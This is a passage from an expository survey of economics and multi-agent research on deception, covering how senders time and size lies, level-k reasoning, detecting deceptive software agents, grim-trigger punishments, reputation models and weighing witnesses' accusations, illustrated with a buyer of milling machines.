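| 10% of senders are honest, instead of 20% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what senders want | 14% | 19% |
| The game ends after period 5 | 14% | 5% |

Equilibrium theory does better here than the baseline suggests. Its prediction for the third row is almost exactly right, although waiting became less common than in the baseline, not more common as the theory predicted. The economists prefer a theory in which a quarter of people plan ahead and the rest assume their opponent behaves the same way in every period. It predicts that about 27 percent of senders will wait, which fits the first two rows well and the next two less well. Its fit to the baseline is unsurprising, because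 they settled on a quarter after seeing those results. Neither theory explains the last row.

People learned quickly from being deceived. Each person played the game several times, always with a new partner. In the last two games of the baseline version, 30 percent of receivers who had already been deceived by the tactic pulled back in the fifth period, compared with 3 percent of those who hadn't. In the version where receivers knew what senders wanted, the figures were 60 and 17 percent, and from the third game on, senders no longer earned clearly more by waiting to lie than by lying early. A buyer that has been deceived this way once, and understands what the seller stood to gain, is much harder to fool the same way again.

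The game is easier than buying milling machines in one respect. Its automated senders never made mistakes, so a single lie exposed a sender for good. Honest sellers of milling machines do make mistakes, so a dishonest seller can pass off a big lie as an error, as Benabou and Laroque's insiders do.

### Reasoning about reasoning

The sender's three plans and the receiver's two expectations form a ladder, on which each step is the best reply to the one before:

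1. A simple dishonest sender lies at random.
2. A receiver that expects this trusts the sender more with every true message.
3. A sender that expects such a receiver tells four truths and then lies.
4. A receiver that expects that sender believes the first four messages and doubts the fifth.
5. A sender that expects such doubt tells the truth in the fifth period too.

Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. It requires theory of mind, and from the third step on it requires beliefs about beliefs, because the sender has to represent what the receiver thinks the sender will do. The number of steps has no limit, but after a few steps the same plans repeat. In Paris, almost nobody reached the fifth step.

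A higher step is not always better, because each is the right reply only to the one just below it. Suppose a receiver thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a lie in the fifth period, but dishonest senders lie at random, so the true chance is 10 percent. The receiver's average loss, before the extra weighting, is 0.58, compared with 0.09 for a receiver with the right belief. The opposite error, expecting 10 percent when the true chance is 80, is about as harmful, with an average loss of 0.65 instead of 0.16.

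A player that doesn't know how many steps ahead its opponent thinks can assume a mix of possible opponents. In the cognitive hierarchy model, some opponents act at random, some think one step ahead, and fewer think many steps ahead. The player picks the best reply to that mix. Experiments with other games suggest that people think an average of about 1.5 steps ahead.

### How would a liar lie?

The Paris senders could choose only when to lie, since each message was either true or false. Most liars must also decide how much to exaggerate. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) uses a cognitive hierarchy to model both how liars make this choice and how receivers try to detect the lie.

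In their game, a sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver can see the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie. If the receiver accepts, the sender scores a point for each red marble reported and the receiver a point for each blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both score as if it had been accepted, but the receiver also loses 5 points.

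A sender that has drawn four red marbles earns 4 points by telling the truth, whatever the receiver does. Claiming seven earns 7 if the receiver accepts and loses 5 if not, so it beats the truth only if the chance of rejection is below 25 percent. Claiming ten beats the truth if that chance is below 40 percent, but a receiver is much more likely to reject a ten.

The receiver can work out a threshold too. Rejecting a report of *k* red marbles is the better choice on average if the chance that it is a lie exceeds 5/*k*. That threshold is 50 percent for a report of ten and 71 percent for a report of seven. Reports of five or fewer are never worth rejecting, even if they are certainly false.

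To estimate the chance that a report is a lie, the receiver needs to know how often each true draw would occur and how often a sender would turn that draw into this report. Eight red marbles come up 30 percent of the time from a box that is 80 percent red, 4 percent of the time from an evenly mixed box, and less than once in ten thousand draws from a box that is 20 percent red. How often a sender would falsely claim eight depends on how likely it thinks the receiver is to reject an eight, which depends on how the receiver thinks senders lie. The model avoids this circularity by starting with receivers who reject at random and adding further reasoning one step at a time.

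Oey and colleagues tested the model on 212 students, who played 100 rounds and switched roles each time. The students thought they were playing another person, but they were playing a computer. In one version, which some of them played, the sender scored for blue marbles instead and so had a reason to report too few reds. In the table, the size of a lie is the average false report when the sender had drawn five reds, as estimated from a fitted line.

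| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, sender scores for red | Average lie, sender scores for blue | Report that receivers accepted most readily, sender scores for red | Same, sender scores for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

Senders told bigger lies when the box made them believable, and they lied more often when the truth was bad for them. Receivers considered both the box and the sender's motive. If they had considered only the box, they would have found two, five and eight reds the most believable in the three rows, whatever the sender stood to gain.

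Two of the averages look odd. With 20 percent red marbles, a sender that scores for red and has drawn five should not report 4.80 on average, because a lower number earns less and telling the truth carries no risk. With 80 percent, the average for senders who scored for blue is off in the opposite direction. Oey and colleagues count every false report as a lie, including slips, and a draw of five is so rare from either box that the line is fitted mostly to other draws. The differences between the rows are better evidence than the individual averages.

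A second experiment, with 258 students, tested whether senders were thinking about the receiver or only about the contents of the box. The receiver now saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw all of them. The window might show mostly red marbles when most of the marbles in the box were blue. The size of people's lies followed the receiver's view, which accounted for about 12 percent of the variation, much more closely than the true contents, which accounted for 0.3 percent. Still, senders' own knowledge influenced their estimates of what the receiver believed.

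This is good evidence that liars adapt their lies to the listener. A seller that knows the buyer has seen last month's service record will tell a story that agrees with it, so the buyer learns more by asking questions first and revealing the record afterwards.

The evidence about receivers is weaker. They could produce much the same pattern just by being wary of claims that favour the speaker, without considering what the sender expects. The experiment shows that receivers adjusted their suspicion sensibly, but not that they caught many liars. An experiment on stolen snacks, presented in 2025, showed a similar imbalance. People playing thieves changed their behaviour to mislead, as a recursive model predicted, but people playing detectives mainly became less certain who had taken the snacks.

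### When scepticism does the deceiver's work

A computer program can carry out this kind of reasoning explicitly. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes two software agents, a would-be deceiver called Donald and a questioner called Ivan. Put in terms of the milling machine, Ivan asks whether the machine ran all day yesterday, because he would take a yes to mean that the bearing is sound. Donald knows that the machine didn't run all day and that the bearing is worn, but he wants Ivan to believe otherwise.

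Donald first simulates Ivan's mind. If he answers "no", Ivan won't conclude that the bearing is sound, and if he answers "yes", Ivan will. So "yes" is the deceptive answer. Donald then estimates whether it will work, by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence that he knows what Ivan believes. In the paper's worked example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and

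0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256,

or about a 26 percent chance of success.

A reckless Donald lies if his estimate is at least 25 percent, and a cautious one only if it is at least 75 percent. If the estimate is too low, he tells the truth. Ivan has similar thresholds. A credulous Ivan believes any answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one requires 0.75. Below his threshold, he believes the opposite of what he hears. With the numbers above, there are four possible outcomes:

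| Donald | Ivan | Donald's answer | Ivan's reaction | Does Ivan end up deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Credulous | Lie | Believes it | Yes |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Lie | Believes the opposite | No |
| Cautious | Credulous | Truth | Believes it | No |
| Cautious | Sceptical | Truth | Believes the opposite | Yes |

In the last row, Donald has given up on deceiving Ivan and answers honestly, but Ivan's suspicion leads him to the false belief Donald had wanted him to have. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception. They conclude that sceptics can deceive themselves with no effort from the deceiver.

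The same thing would happen with other numbers, because Donald estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust by two fractions, so his estimate can't be higher than that trust. A cautious Donald therefore never lies to anyone whose trust is below 0.75. That is exactly when a sceptical Ivan refuses to believe him, so Ivan doesn't benefit from the honesty his distrust brings about.

The result depends on Ivan concluding the opposite of what he is told. If trust of 0.4 means a 40 percent chance that the answer is true, "no" is the better guess after a "yes". At 0.6, "yes" is the better guess, but a sceptical Ivan still concludes "no". The paper also takes the three numbers as given, though in practice a seller would often misjudge how much a buyer trusts it.

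Donald can't deliberately exploit Ivan's scepticism, because in his simulations he always assumes that Ivan will believe what he hears. A deceiver who thought one step further would tell a sceptic the truth to mislead him, as Pavel could have done with Trofim. If Donald did this, Ivan's distrust would no longer keep him honest in any useful sense.

### Noticing a deception without understanding it

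An agent that thinks one step ahead is vulnerable to one that thinks two steps ahead. It can't escape this by thinking harder within its own model, because correctly modeling every opponent, including those that model it, would require it to contain a complete model of itself. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue that such an agent can still notice that something is wrong without knowing what.

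ℵ-IPOMDP builds on a standard planning framework called the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). In an IPOMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to its opponent's possible types, where a type includes what the opponent wants and believes. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. The addition to this framework is named after the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ).

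Their main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, from nothing to all of it in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, but one always keeps at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. The receiver's best plan is to refuse low offers from these two so that they offer more, and to accept anything from the random sender, since refusing won't change its next offer.

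A deeper sender can simulate all this. It opens with a generous offer that neither of the bargaining senders would be likely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, such senders kept between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never detected the deception. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar trick in a simulated market, where a buyer faked interest in an item it didn't want so that the seller would lower the price of the one it did.

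The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular series of offers, so no series counts against it directly. Yet a random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less less than once in a million games. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this poor fit because it only compares the types on the receiver's list, which has no "none of these" option, and the other types explain the generous opening even worse.

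The ℵ-mechanism adds that option, with two checks on each type:

- Is the behaviour typical? The receiver simulates many series of offers from that type and compares them with the real one. One way of doing this is to compress each series with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. A series that repeats the same low offer shrinks much more than a random one, which gives the deceiver away.
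- Is the reward typical? The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that type by now and checks that its actual earnings fall within the usual range.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When none is left, it concludes that it faces an opponent outside its model and stops using its beliefs to choose actions. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every offer until the game ends. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Refusing hurts both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will predict this response and try to avoid triggering it.

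### What the alarm achieves

The deceiver in these tests knows exactly how the alarm works. It still pretends to be random, but it now has to vary its offers so that they don't compress too well, and make enough good ones to keep the receiver's earnings in the expected range. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The sender that insisted on keeping half the money played only when the checks were lenient, because it couldn't pass stricter ones as random and still make a profit.

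A smaller gap does not mean the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness. Against the less greedy deceiver, some reduced the receiver's earnings only a little compared with having no alarm, but others cut them by more than half because the game ended early. Against a sender that really was random, strict settings led the receiver to mistake honest randomness for deceit, and it again lost most of what it could have earned. The best settings differed for each opponent, and the receiver doesn't know in advance which one it will meet.

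The second game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. One of two tables is chosen at random and applies for twelve rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time, and the column player loses the amount shown where they meet.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
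| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the row player may know which table applies. If it is table 1, a simple row player picks the top row, which is better on average, and so reveals the table. The column player then picks the middle and loses nothing. A row player that thinks a step further picks the bottom row first. The column player takes this as a sign of table 2, picks left and loses 4. But a column player that thinks further still recognizes the bluff and picks right, so the row player loses 2.

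The bluffer is now the one that can't understand its opponent, and without the ℵ-mechanism it attributes its losses to chance. With the mechanism, it notices that no column player it can imagine would keep choosing the right column. It switches to the row whose worst outcome is least bad, which in table 1 is the top row, the honest choice. Its opponent moves to the middle column, and both end up with nothing. The mechanism works well here because there is a safe choice and it happens to be the honest one. For a buyer of milling machines, the two-hour test run is a similar fallback.

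These results all come from simulations with short lists of possible opponents and no conversation. The alarm also responds only to anomalies, and a sender that tells four truths before a large lie produces none in those first four messages. They match what an honest sender would send, and the receiver earns what it expects, so neither check can fail until the money is gone. Alon and colleagues recognize the problem of last-minute betrayal and suggest that the agent should act defensively towards the end, but they didn't build this in. A buyer facing that kind of seller needs to consider stakes and timing, as in Sobel's model.

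### Suspicion without a deceiver

An opponent's behaviour can look strange for many innocent reasons. The agent's list of types may be too short, or its starting probabilities wrong. The opponent may make occasional mistakes, or may be simpler than any type on the list, and the alarm can't distinguish that from an opponent who is cleverer than any of them. The alarm can also go off when the opponent is too generous, since unexpectedly high earnings fall outside the usual range too. The agent might be wrong to relax that check, because generosity can be bait.

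Alon and colleagues see a possible link to paranoia. One explanation of paranoid thinking is that people read too many layers of intention into what others do. Under their model, an oversensitive alarm would also make someone feel deceived, without any elaborate theory of who was deceiving them or why. They haven't tested this on patients.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the check is fairly accurate. Suppose 5 sellers in 100 are deceivers too clever for the buyer to model, and the buyer's alarm flags 60 percent of them and 5 percent of the rest, who are honest. It will flag 3 deceivers and about 5 honest sellers, so the buyer should be about 39 percent sure that a flagged seller is deceiving it. That is a good reason to inspect the next machine but a poor one for a grim trigger, under which the buyer never deals with the seller again and so sees no further evidence that could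 show it was wrong. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the alarm's yes or no with a degree of confidence, so that the buyer can respond more mildly when the evidence is weak.

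## Choosing whether to cut off, check or forgive

Two buyers that are each 39 percent sure a seller is deceiving them can sensibly act differently, because the best response depends on the stakes and on how the seller will react.

### When to check

Suppose that relying on a false statement about a milling machine would cost the buyer 100, and a mechanic's inspection costs 10. The buyer should inspect if

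**probability of deception × loss > cost of checking,**

which here means a probability above 10 percent. This is the chance that the statement is a lie, not the chance that the seller is dishonest. In the earlier market, 20 percent of sellers were dishonest and lied half the time, so the chance of a lie was exactly 10 percent. Honest mistakes added another 4 points. An inspection finds a worn bearing whether or not the seller knew about it, so the buyer should count mistakes too, and on these figures it should inspect even before it has caught anyone lying.

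The buyer can also walk away. Suppose a sound machine is worth 40 more to the buyer than its price. If the chance of a fault is *p*, inspecting first earns 40 × (1 − *p*) − 10 on average, which is better than walking away when *p* is below 75 percent. The buyer should therefore rely on the seller below 10 percent, inspect between 10 and 75 percent, and walk away above that. If the mechanic misses one fault in ten, the range for inspecting narrows to 11 to 60 percent.

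After one false statement, the buyer in that market put the probability that the seller was honest at 29 percent, so the seller's next statement had about a 37 percent chance of being false. Even a seller known to be dishonest lies only half the time. Both chances of a false statement are well within the range where the buyer should inspect, so low trust alone doesn't justify refusing to deal with a seller when inspections are cheap and reliable. The better argument for cutting sellers off is that the threat may keep them honest.

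### One lie and I never believe you again

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, trace this threat to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The receiver believes the sender until it discovers a lie, then ignores everything the sender says. This is a grim trigger, like the one in the ultimatum game.

Their simplest game can describe the milling machine sales. Each month, one seller offers the buyer a machine. Two-thirds of the machines are faulty, and the buyer learns whether a machine is faulty only after deciding whether to buy it. The seller earns 3 from any sale. An honest seller whom the buyer believes sells one machine in three and averages 1 a month. If the buyer ignores what the seller says, the seller sells nothing, because a machine of unknown condition is probably faulty.

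Lying about a faulty machine therefore gains the seller 3 now and loses it 1 in every later month. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 earned next month. It can also stand for the chance that the relationship lasts another month. Honesty pays if

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means δ must be at least 0.75. If δ is the chance of another month, that is a relationship with an average length of four months. If the buyer discovers only half of all lies, a lie costs half as much on average and δ must be at least 0.86.

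### What mistakes do to a permanent punishment

The rule works badly if the buyer sometimes sees a lie where there was none. If the buyer falsely detects a lie in 2 percent of months, an honest relationship lasts 50 months on average, and half end within 35. The threat also deters slightly less, because the seller may lose the buyer's trust even if it stays honest, so the discount factor now has to be at least 0.77.

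A buyer could instead ignore the seller for a fixed period and then believe it again. With a discount factor of 0.9, four months of lost sales cost the seller 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or 3.10, just more than it gains by lying. If false detections occur in 2 percent of months, four months is not quite enough to deter lying, but five is. The table shows the total months of trust an honest seller can expect if the discount factor is the chance of another month.

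| Chance of another month | No false detections | 2% false detections, permanent distrust | 2% false detections, five months' distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 34 | 91 |

The two punishments do about the same harm in a short relationship, but in a long one, permanent distrust makes an honest seller and its buyer lose two-thirds of the months in which they could have traded.

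Researchers find a similar pattern in games without messages. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), players make occasional mistakes, so a grim trigger inevitably ends in permanent defection, while the Forgiver strategy soon returns to cooperation. Forgiving lowers a player's payoff at first, so it is worthwhile only if future cooperation is valuable enough. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with a grim trigger in simulations where players make mistakes 2, 10 or 30 percent of the time. The advantage of limited retaliation grows with the error rate.

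### Why the threat may not be credible

Permanent disbelief is also hard to keep up, even when the buyer never makes mistakes. Once it begins, the seller sells nothing and the buyer misses out on every sound machine. Both would do better to start again, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the buyer to a parent who has told a child that one lie will end all trust. The parent doesn't want to carry out the threat, and a child who realizes this has less reason to be honest.

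The threat to ignore the seller forever is credible in standard game theory, because ignoring a sender is the best reply when the sender's messages carry no information. Kivinen and Kuzmics apply a stricter test, which Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed in 1989. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both sides would want to swap for another that can arise under the same plan. The threat fails this test because both sides prefer the honest trading they had before.

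They prove that no plan that passes the test gives the receiver a payoff close to what it would get from full honesty, however patient the players are. The argument runs as follows:

1. A punishment for the sender must leave the receiver at least as well off as normal play, or both sides would want to end it.
2. If normal play already gives the receiver its highest possible payoff, the punishment must do so too.
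3. Only one arrangement gives the receiver that much: the sender tells the truth and the receiver acts on it fully.
4. A sender can profit by lying to a receiver that believes it, so this arrangement is no punishment.

The full proof extends this to payoffs just below the maximum. It requires that the receiver have a different best action for each possible truth, and that the sender sometimes prefer another of those actions.

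### The compromise that survives

In the milling machine example, let the buyer's payoff be the share of months in which it decides correctly, by buying a sound machine or refusing a faulty one. Without any advice it refuses everything and is right two-thirds of the time. With honest advice that it always follows, it is right every time. Under the stricter test, its payoff can approach five-sixths but not reach it. Plans that come close have three phases, with roughly these probabilities:

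- **Normal trading.** The seller tells the truth. The buyer follows its advice three-quarters of the time and otherwise buys whatever is on offer. The buyer is right five-sixths of the time, and the seller earns 1.5 a month.
- **After the seller breaks the agreement.** The seller still has to tell the truth, but the buyer follows its advice only half the time and otherwise refuses to buy. The buyer is again right five-sixths of the time, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The seller earns 0.5 a month. Lying would raise this to 1.5 at most, no more than it earns in normal trading.
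- **After the buyer breaks the agreement.** The buyer believes everything it hears, but the seller recommends every machine, sound or faulty, a little over a quarter of the time.

Each punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds and restarts if the offender breaks the agreement again. A seller caught lying therefore regains the buyer's trust by telling the truth during those rounds, while the buyer only partly believes it.

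The compromise is expensive for the buyer, which in one month out of six buys a machine even though the seller has truthfully said it is faulty. A buyer could make a similar concession by paying a little extra for sound machines. Kivinen and Kuzmics suggest both options for a consumer who wants a trusting relationship with a seller. The seller then has a share of the gains to lose if it lies, and the buyer can take that share away without hurting itself.

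How much the receiver loses by compromising depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. In another of their games, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants a higher number. The receiver does worse as the sender's bias grows, but even when the bias is enormous, the receiver can keep its average squared error to about 0.017, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the sender.

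These results depend on strong assumptions about what the players can see. In the main model, both players learn each other's full strategy after every round, including what the sender would have said if the truth had been different. The main theorem still holds if they see only the actual truth, message and action. Under this weaker assumption, though, the three-phase plan in the milling machine game passes only a slightly looser test, in which the players don't renegotiate for tiny gains. Even the weaker assumption requires the buyer to find out whether each machine it refused was sound, which few buyers do.

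The model also assumes that the seller is never mistaken and that the buyer has no other source of information. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a minister who can neither replace a senior official nor learn the facts from anyone else. A buyer with a good mechanic or several sellers to choose from is in a stronger position.

### What people agree to

An experiment suggests that people find such compromises on their own if they can talk. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020), pairs played a repeated game with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. An investment was equally likely to be good or bad. The sender knew which, and advised the receiver whether to invest. The receiver could then invest fully, partly or not at all, and the sender earned 1, 1/3 or nothing, respectively. Receivers did best to invest fully when the investment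 was good and not at all when it was bad. Without information, their best choice was to invest partly.

The threat of permanent disbelief can't keep a sender honest here if the receiver follows its advice fully. An honest sender would average 1/2 per round and an ignored one 1/3. A sender that lied about a bad investment would gain 1 immediately and lose only 1/6 in each later round, so it would stay honest only if the discount factor were at least 0.86. If the receiver instead invests partly on bad news, the sender gains 2/3 by lying and loses 1/3 in each later round, so a discount factor of 0.67 is enough to keep it honest.

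According to the experiment's *Online Appendix* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019), senders who couldn't chat with their partners told the truth about bad investments 26 percent of the time in the last eight games, compared with 80 percent for those who could chat before playing. In about 77 percent of the chats, pairs mentioned the sharing plan of investing partly on bad news, but only 7 percent of those chats clearly stated a punishment for breaking it. Pairs mentioned using the advice to the full in about 7 percent of all chats.

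Wilson and Vespa conclude that pairs without chat failed to coordinate on how to divide the gains from honesty. A buyer that wants an honest seller may therefore do better to discuss what the seller gains from honesty than to threaten never to believe the seller again. The experiment doesn't show how pairs would recover if one lied after both had agreed not to.

### Senders who mind lying

So far, the seller has avoided lying only because of the consequences. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) studies a patient sender who also finds each lie unpleasant. Only the sender knows how unpleasant, and this never changes. A series of receivers each deal with the sender once, after seeing all its past recommendations and whether they were right.

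Let a sale be worth 1 to the seller, and again let one machine in three be sound. If buyers knew exactly how much the seller minded lying, and it minded less than a sale was worth, it could earn at most 1/3 a round in the long run. Their uncertainty lets it earn more. An earlier version of the paper (Pei, 2020) gives a formula for the most that a sender with lying cost *c* can earn when the highest cost buyers think possible is *C*, which is below 1, and a fraction *p* of machines are sound:

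*p* × [1 + (*C* − *c*) / (2*p* + *C*(1 − 2*p*))].

A seller that doesn't mind lying at all can earn up to 0.53 if *C* is 0.5, and up to 0.64 if *C* is 0.9, by behaving much like the seller that minds lying most, whose recommendations buyers trust more. The rarity of that scrupulous seller only affects how long an imitator takes to build its reputation, which hardly matters if the imitator is patient. The seller that minds lying most has no one more scrupulous to imitate and earns 1/3.

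In the equilibria that achieve these payoffs, a lie damages a seller's reputation but doesn't destroy it. Even the most scrupulous kind of seller sometimes lies, so buyers can't rule out that a seller is of that kind after one falsehood. A dishonest seller can therefore exploit its reputation and then rebuild it. Buyers gain little from being this forgiving. As *C* approaches 1, a seller with no qualms can earn almost as much as if it recommended every sound machine and half the faulty ones. Half its recommendations would then be false, and buyers would do no better by following them than by buying nothing.

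The result changes if buyers think some sellers would never lie, however much they would gain. Imitating such a seller means never lying, so dishonest sellers lose some of their chances to lie without being recognized. Pei finds that dishonest sellers can regain their best payoffs if sellers can also announce at the start whether they are ethical. He treats his main result as a proof of concept, since it covers only the best equilibria for the sender (here, the seller) in one kind of game.

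### A name for keeping one's word

A seller may also want a reputation for honesty so that buyers will believe good news. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) model a firm that promises a level of quality before each customer decides whether to trust it. An honest firm always keeps its word, while an opportunistic one may not. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word.

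Suppose high quality is cheap to provide in 80 percent of periods and expensive in the rest. If customers trust the firm, it earns 1 by providing high quality in a cheap period and loses 1 by providing it in an expensive one. A firm that must always provide high quality to protect its reputation averages 0.6 per period, while a firm known for honesty can limit its promises of high quality to the cheap periods and average 0.8.

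A firm may keep its word every time and still not be trusted. If customers think that only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality, an honest firm avoids that promise and always announces low quality, so customers learn nothing from its record. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do prevents this. If each period there is a 1 percent chance that it can provide only high quality, and a 1 percent chance that it can provide only low quality, an honest firm must sometimes promise high quality, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. Whenever they wrongly doubt the promise, the firm improves its record by keeping it, so their doubts can't last. A patient firm is then guaranteed a payoff of at least about 0.78 in every equilibrium.

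This assumes that customers see whether the firm kept its word even when the previous customer didn't trust it. A buyer that has cut off a seller usually gets no such evidence. It could keep making small purchases to get some, but the Paris experiment showed that a patient liar can keep its word on these too.

### Whether to punish the lie or the deception

A buyer also has to decide what counts as an offence. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) distinguish between a penalty for departing from the literal truth and a penalty for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. The distinction matters because words describe things imperfectly. A grading scale might rate a machine badly for rust that doesn't affect how it cuts, so a seller that sticks to the scale would pass on a misleading grade.

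The table applies their formulas to a case where the true condition of machines and the errors in the grading scale vary by the same amount. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of true condition.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Variation in true condition that the buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 99% |
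| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 53% |

A heavy penalty for lying nearly eliminates exaggeration but leaves the grade barely more informative than the scale itself. A heavy penalty for deception makes the seller correct the scale's errors. The seller also exaggerates more, but the buyer expects this and subtracts the exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour strong penalties for deception with some tolerance for lying. However, their buyer knows exactly what the seller wants. A buyer that doesn't know this could take the exaggeration at face value, and it will usually find a false grade easier to prove than a false impression.

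### Distrust, inspections and who pays for them

Inspections and distrust can work together. Suppose the buyer can no longer trace a fault to the seller after a sale, so it catches lies only by inspecting machines at random before it pays. If it merely cancels the sale when it catches a lie, the seller loses nothing by trying, since an honest answer would not have sold the machine either. The more the seller stands to lose afterwards, the fewer inspections the buyer needs. With the earlier gain of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are:

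| What the buyer does after catching a lie | Share of recommended machines it must inspect |
|---|---|
| Cancels the sale | 100% |
| Also ignores the seller for five months | 45% |
| Also ignores the seller permanently | 25% |

Threatening permanent distrust saves the buyer the most on inspections, provided that the mechanic doesn't make mistakes and the buyer would carry out the threat. When inspections are cheap, the buyer can use a shorter punishment and lose less when the mechanic makes a mistake.

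The buyer could also keep trading after a lie but make the seller pay for inspections. In the original example, where faults come to light after every round, charging the seller 0.75 for each monthly inspection for six months would deter lying. The buyer would lose nothing and would still get every sound machine, so it would have no reason to end the charges early. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that their limit on the receiver's payoff need not hold when the receiver can punish the sender in this way without hurting itself.

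A buyer loses nothing by permanently cutting off a seller that lies if another seller offers the same machines on the same terms. The threat to do so is then credible, but it may not worry a seller that can easily find another buyer who hasn't heard about the lie.

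## Using what others say about who lies

A seller that lies has more to lose if buyers warn one another about it. But a false warning is as easy to send as a true one. A rival gains by calling an honest seller a liar, and a dishonest seller's friend gains by praising it. If buyers believe every accusation, liars can easily ruin honest competitors.

The buyer could ignore such reports and learn only from its own dealings. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, considered banning the use of such reports in networks of devices that pass on one another's data, and concluded that a ban has more drawbacks than allowing reports and coping with the false ones. If a buyer that purchases a milling machine every few years relied only on its own dealings, it would discover most dishonest sellers only by losing money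 to them.

### What an accusation is worth

Before combining witnesses' reports, the buyer should estimate how reliable each witness is and check whether the witnesses formed their views independently. A witness's reliability consists of two rates: how often it accuses dishonest sellers and how often it accuses honest ones.

Suppose 20 percent of sellers are dishonest, so the odds that a seller is dishonest start at 1 to 4. A witness accuses 90 percent of dishonest sellers and 20 percent of honest ones. After one accusation the odds are

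1/4 × 0.90/0.20 = 1.125/1,

or about 53 percent. As with the buyer's alarm earlier, many of the accusations are false because most sellers are honest.

A second, independent accusation multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. If the second witness only repeats the first, it would have made the accusation whether or not the seller was honest. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the second accusation doesn't change the odds.

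| What the buyer hears | Chance that the seller is dishonest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One accusation | 53% |
| Two independent accusations | 84% |
| Two accusations, the second copied | 53% |
| Two accusations, from a second witness that copies half the time | 64% |
| One accusation and one independent all-clear | 12% |

In the last row, the all-clear outweighs the accusation because this witness accuses honest sellers fairly often but rarely clears a dishonest one. An all-clear therefore divides the odds of dishonesty by 8, while an accusation multiplies them by only 4.5.

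The buyer can check for copying by asking each witness what it saw first-hand, and when. Even first-hand witnesses can share a mistake, for example if the same careless mechanic inspected all their machines.

The witness's motives matter as well. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the witness is a rival that accuses everyone. Its accusation then raises the chance that the seller is dishonest to only 35 percent. It also raises the chance that the witness is a rival to 56 percent, because rivals accuse far more often than fair witnesses do.

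### Learning which witnesses to believe

The buyer rarely knows a witness's error rates in advance. *Metrics for Computing Trust in a Multi-Agent Environment* (Bista, Dahal and colleagues, 2013) describes two families of methods for handling unfair ratings. Endogenous methods look for suspicious patterns in the ratings themselves, such as a rating far from all the others. Exogenous methods weight each rating according to the rater's reputation. Endogenous methods often assume that most witnesses are honest, which can fail badly with a new seller. If no honest buyer has dealt with the seller yet, the only witnesses are those with a reason to lie.

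Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, proposed an exogenous method. Applied to the milling machine, it has five steps:

1. The buyer asks its neighbours about a seller. Those that have dealt with the seller report their experience, and the others suggest whom to ask next.
2. Witnesses report only what they have observed themselves, never an opinion they have pieced together from others. This keeps the buyer from counting the same evidence twice.
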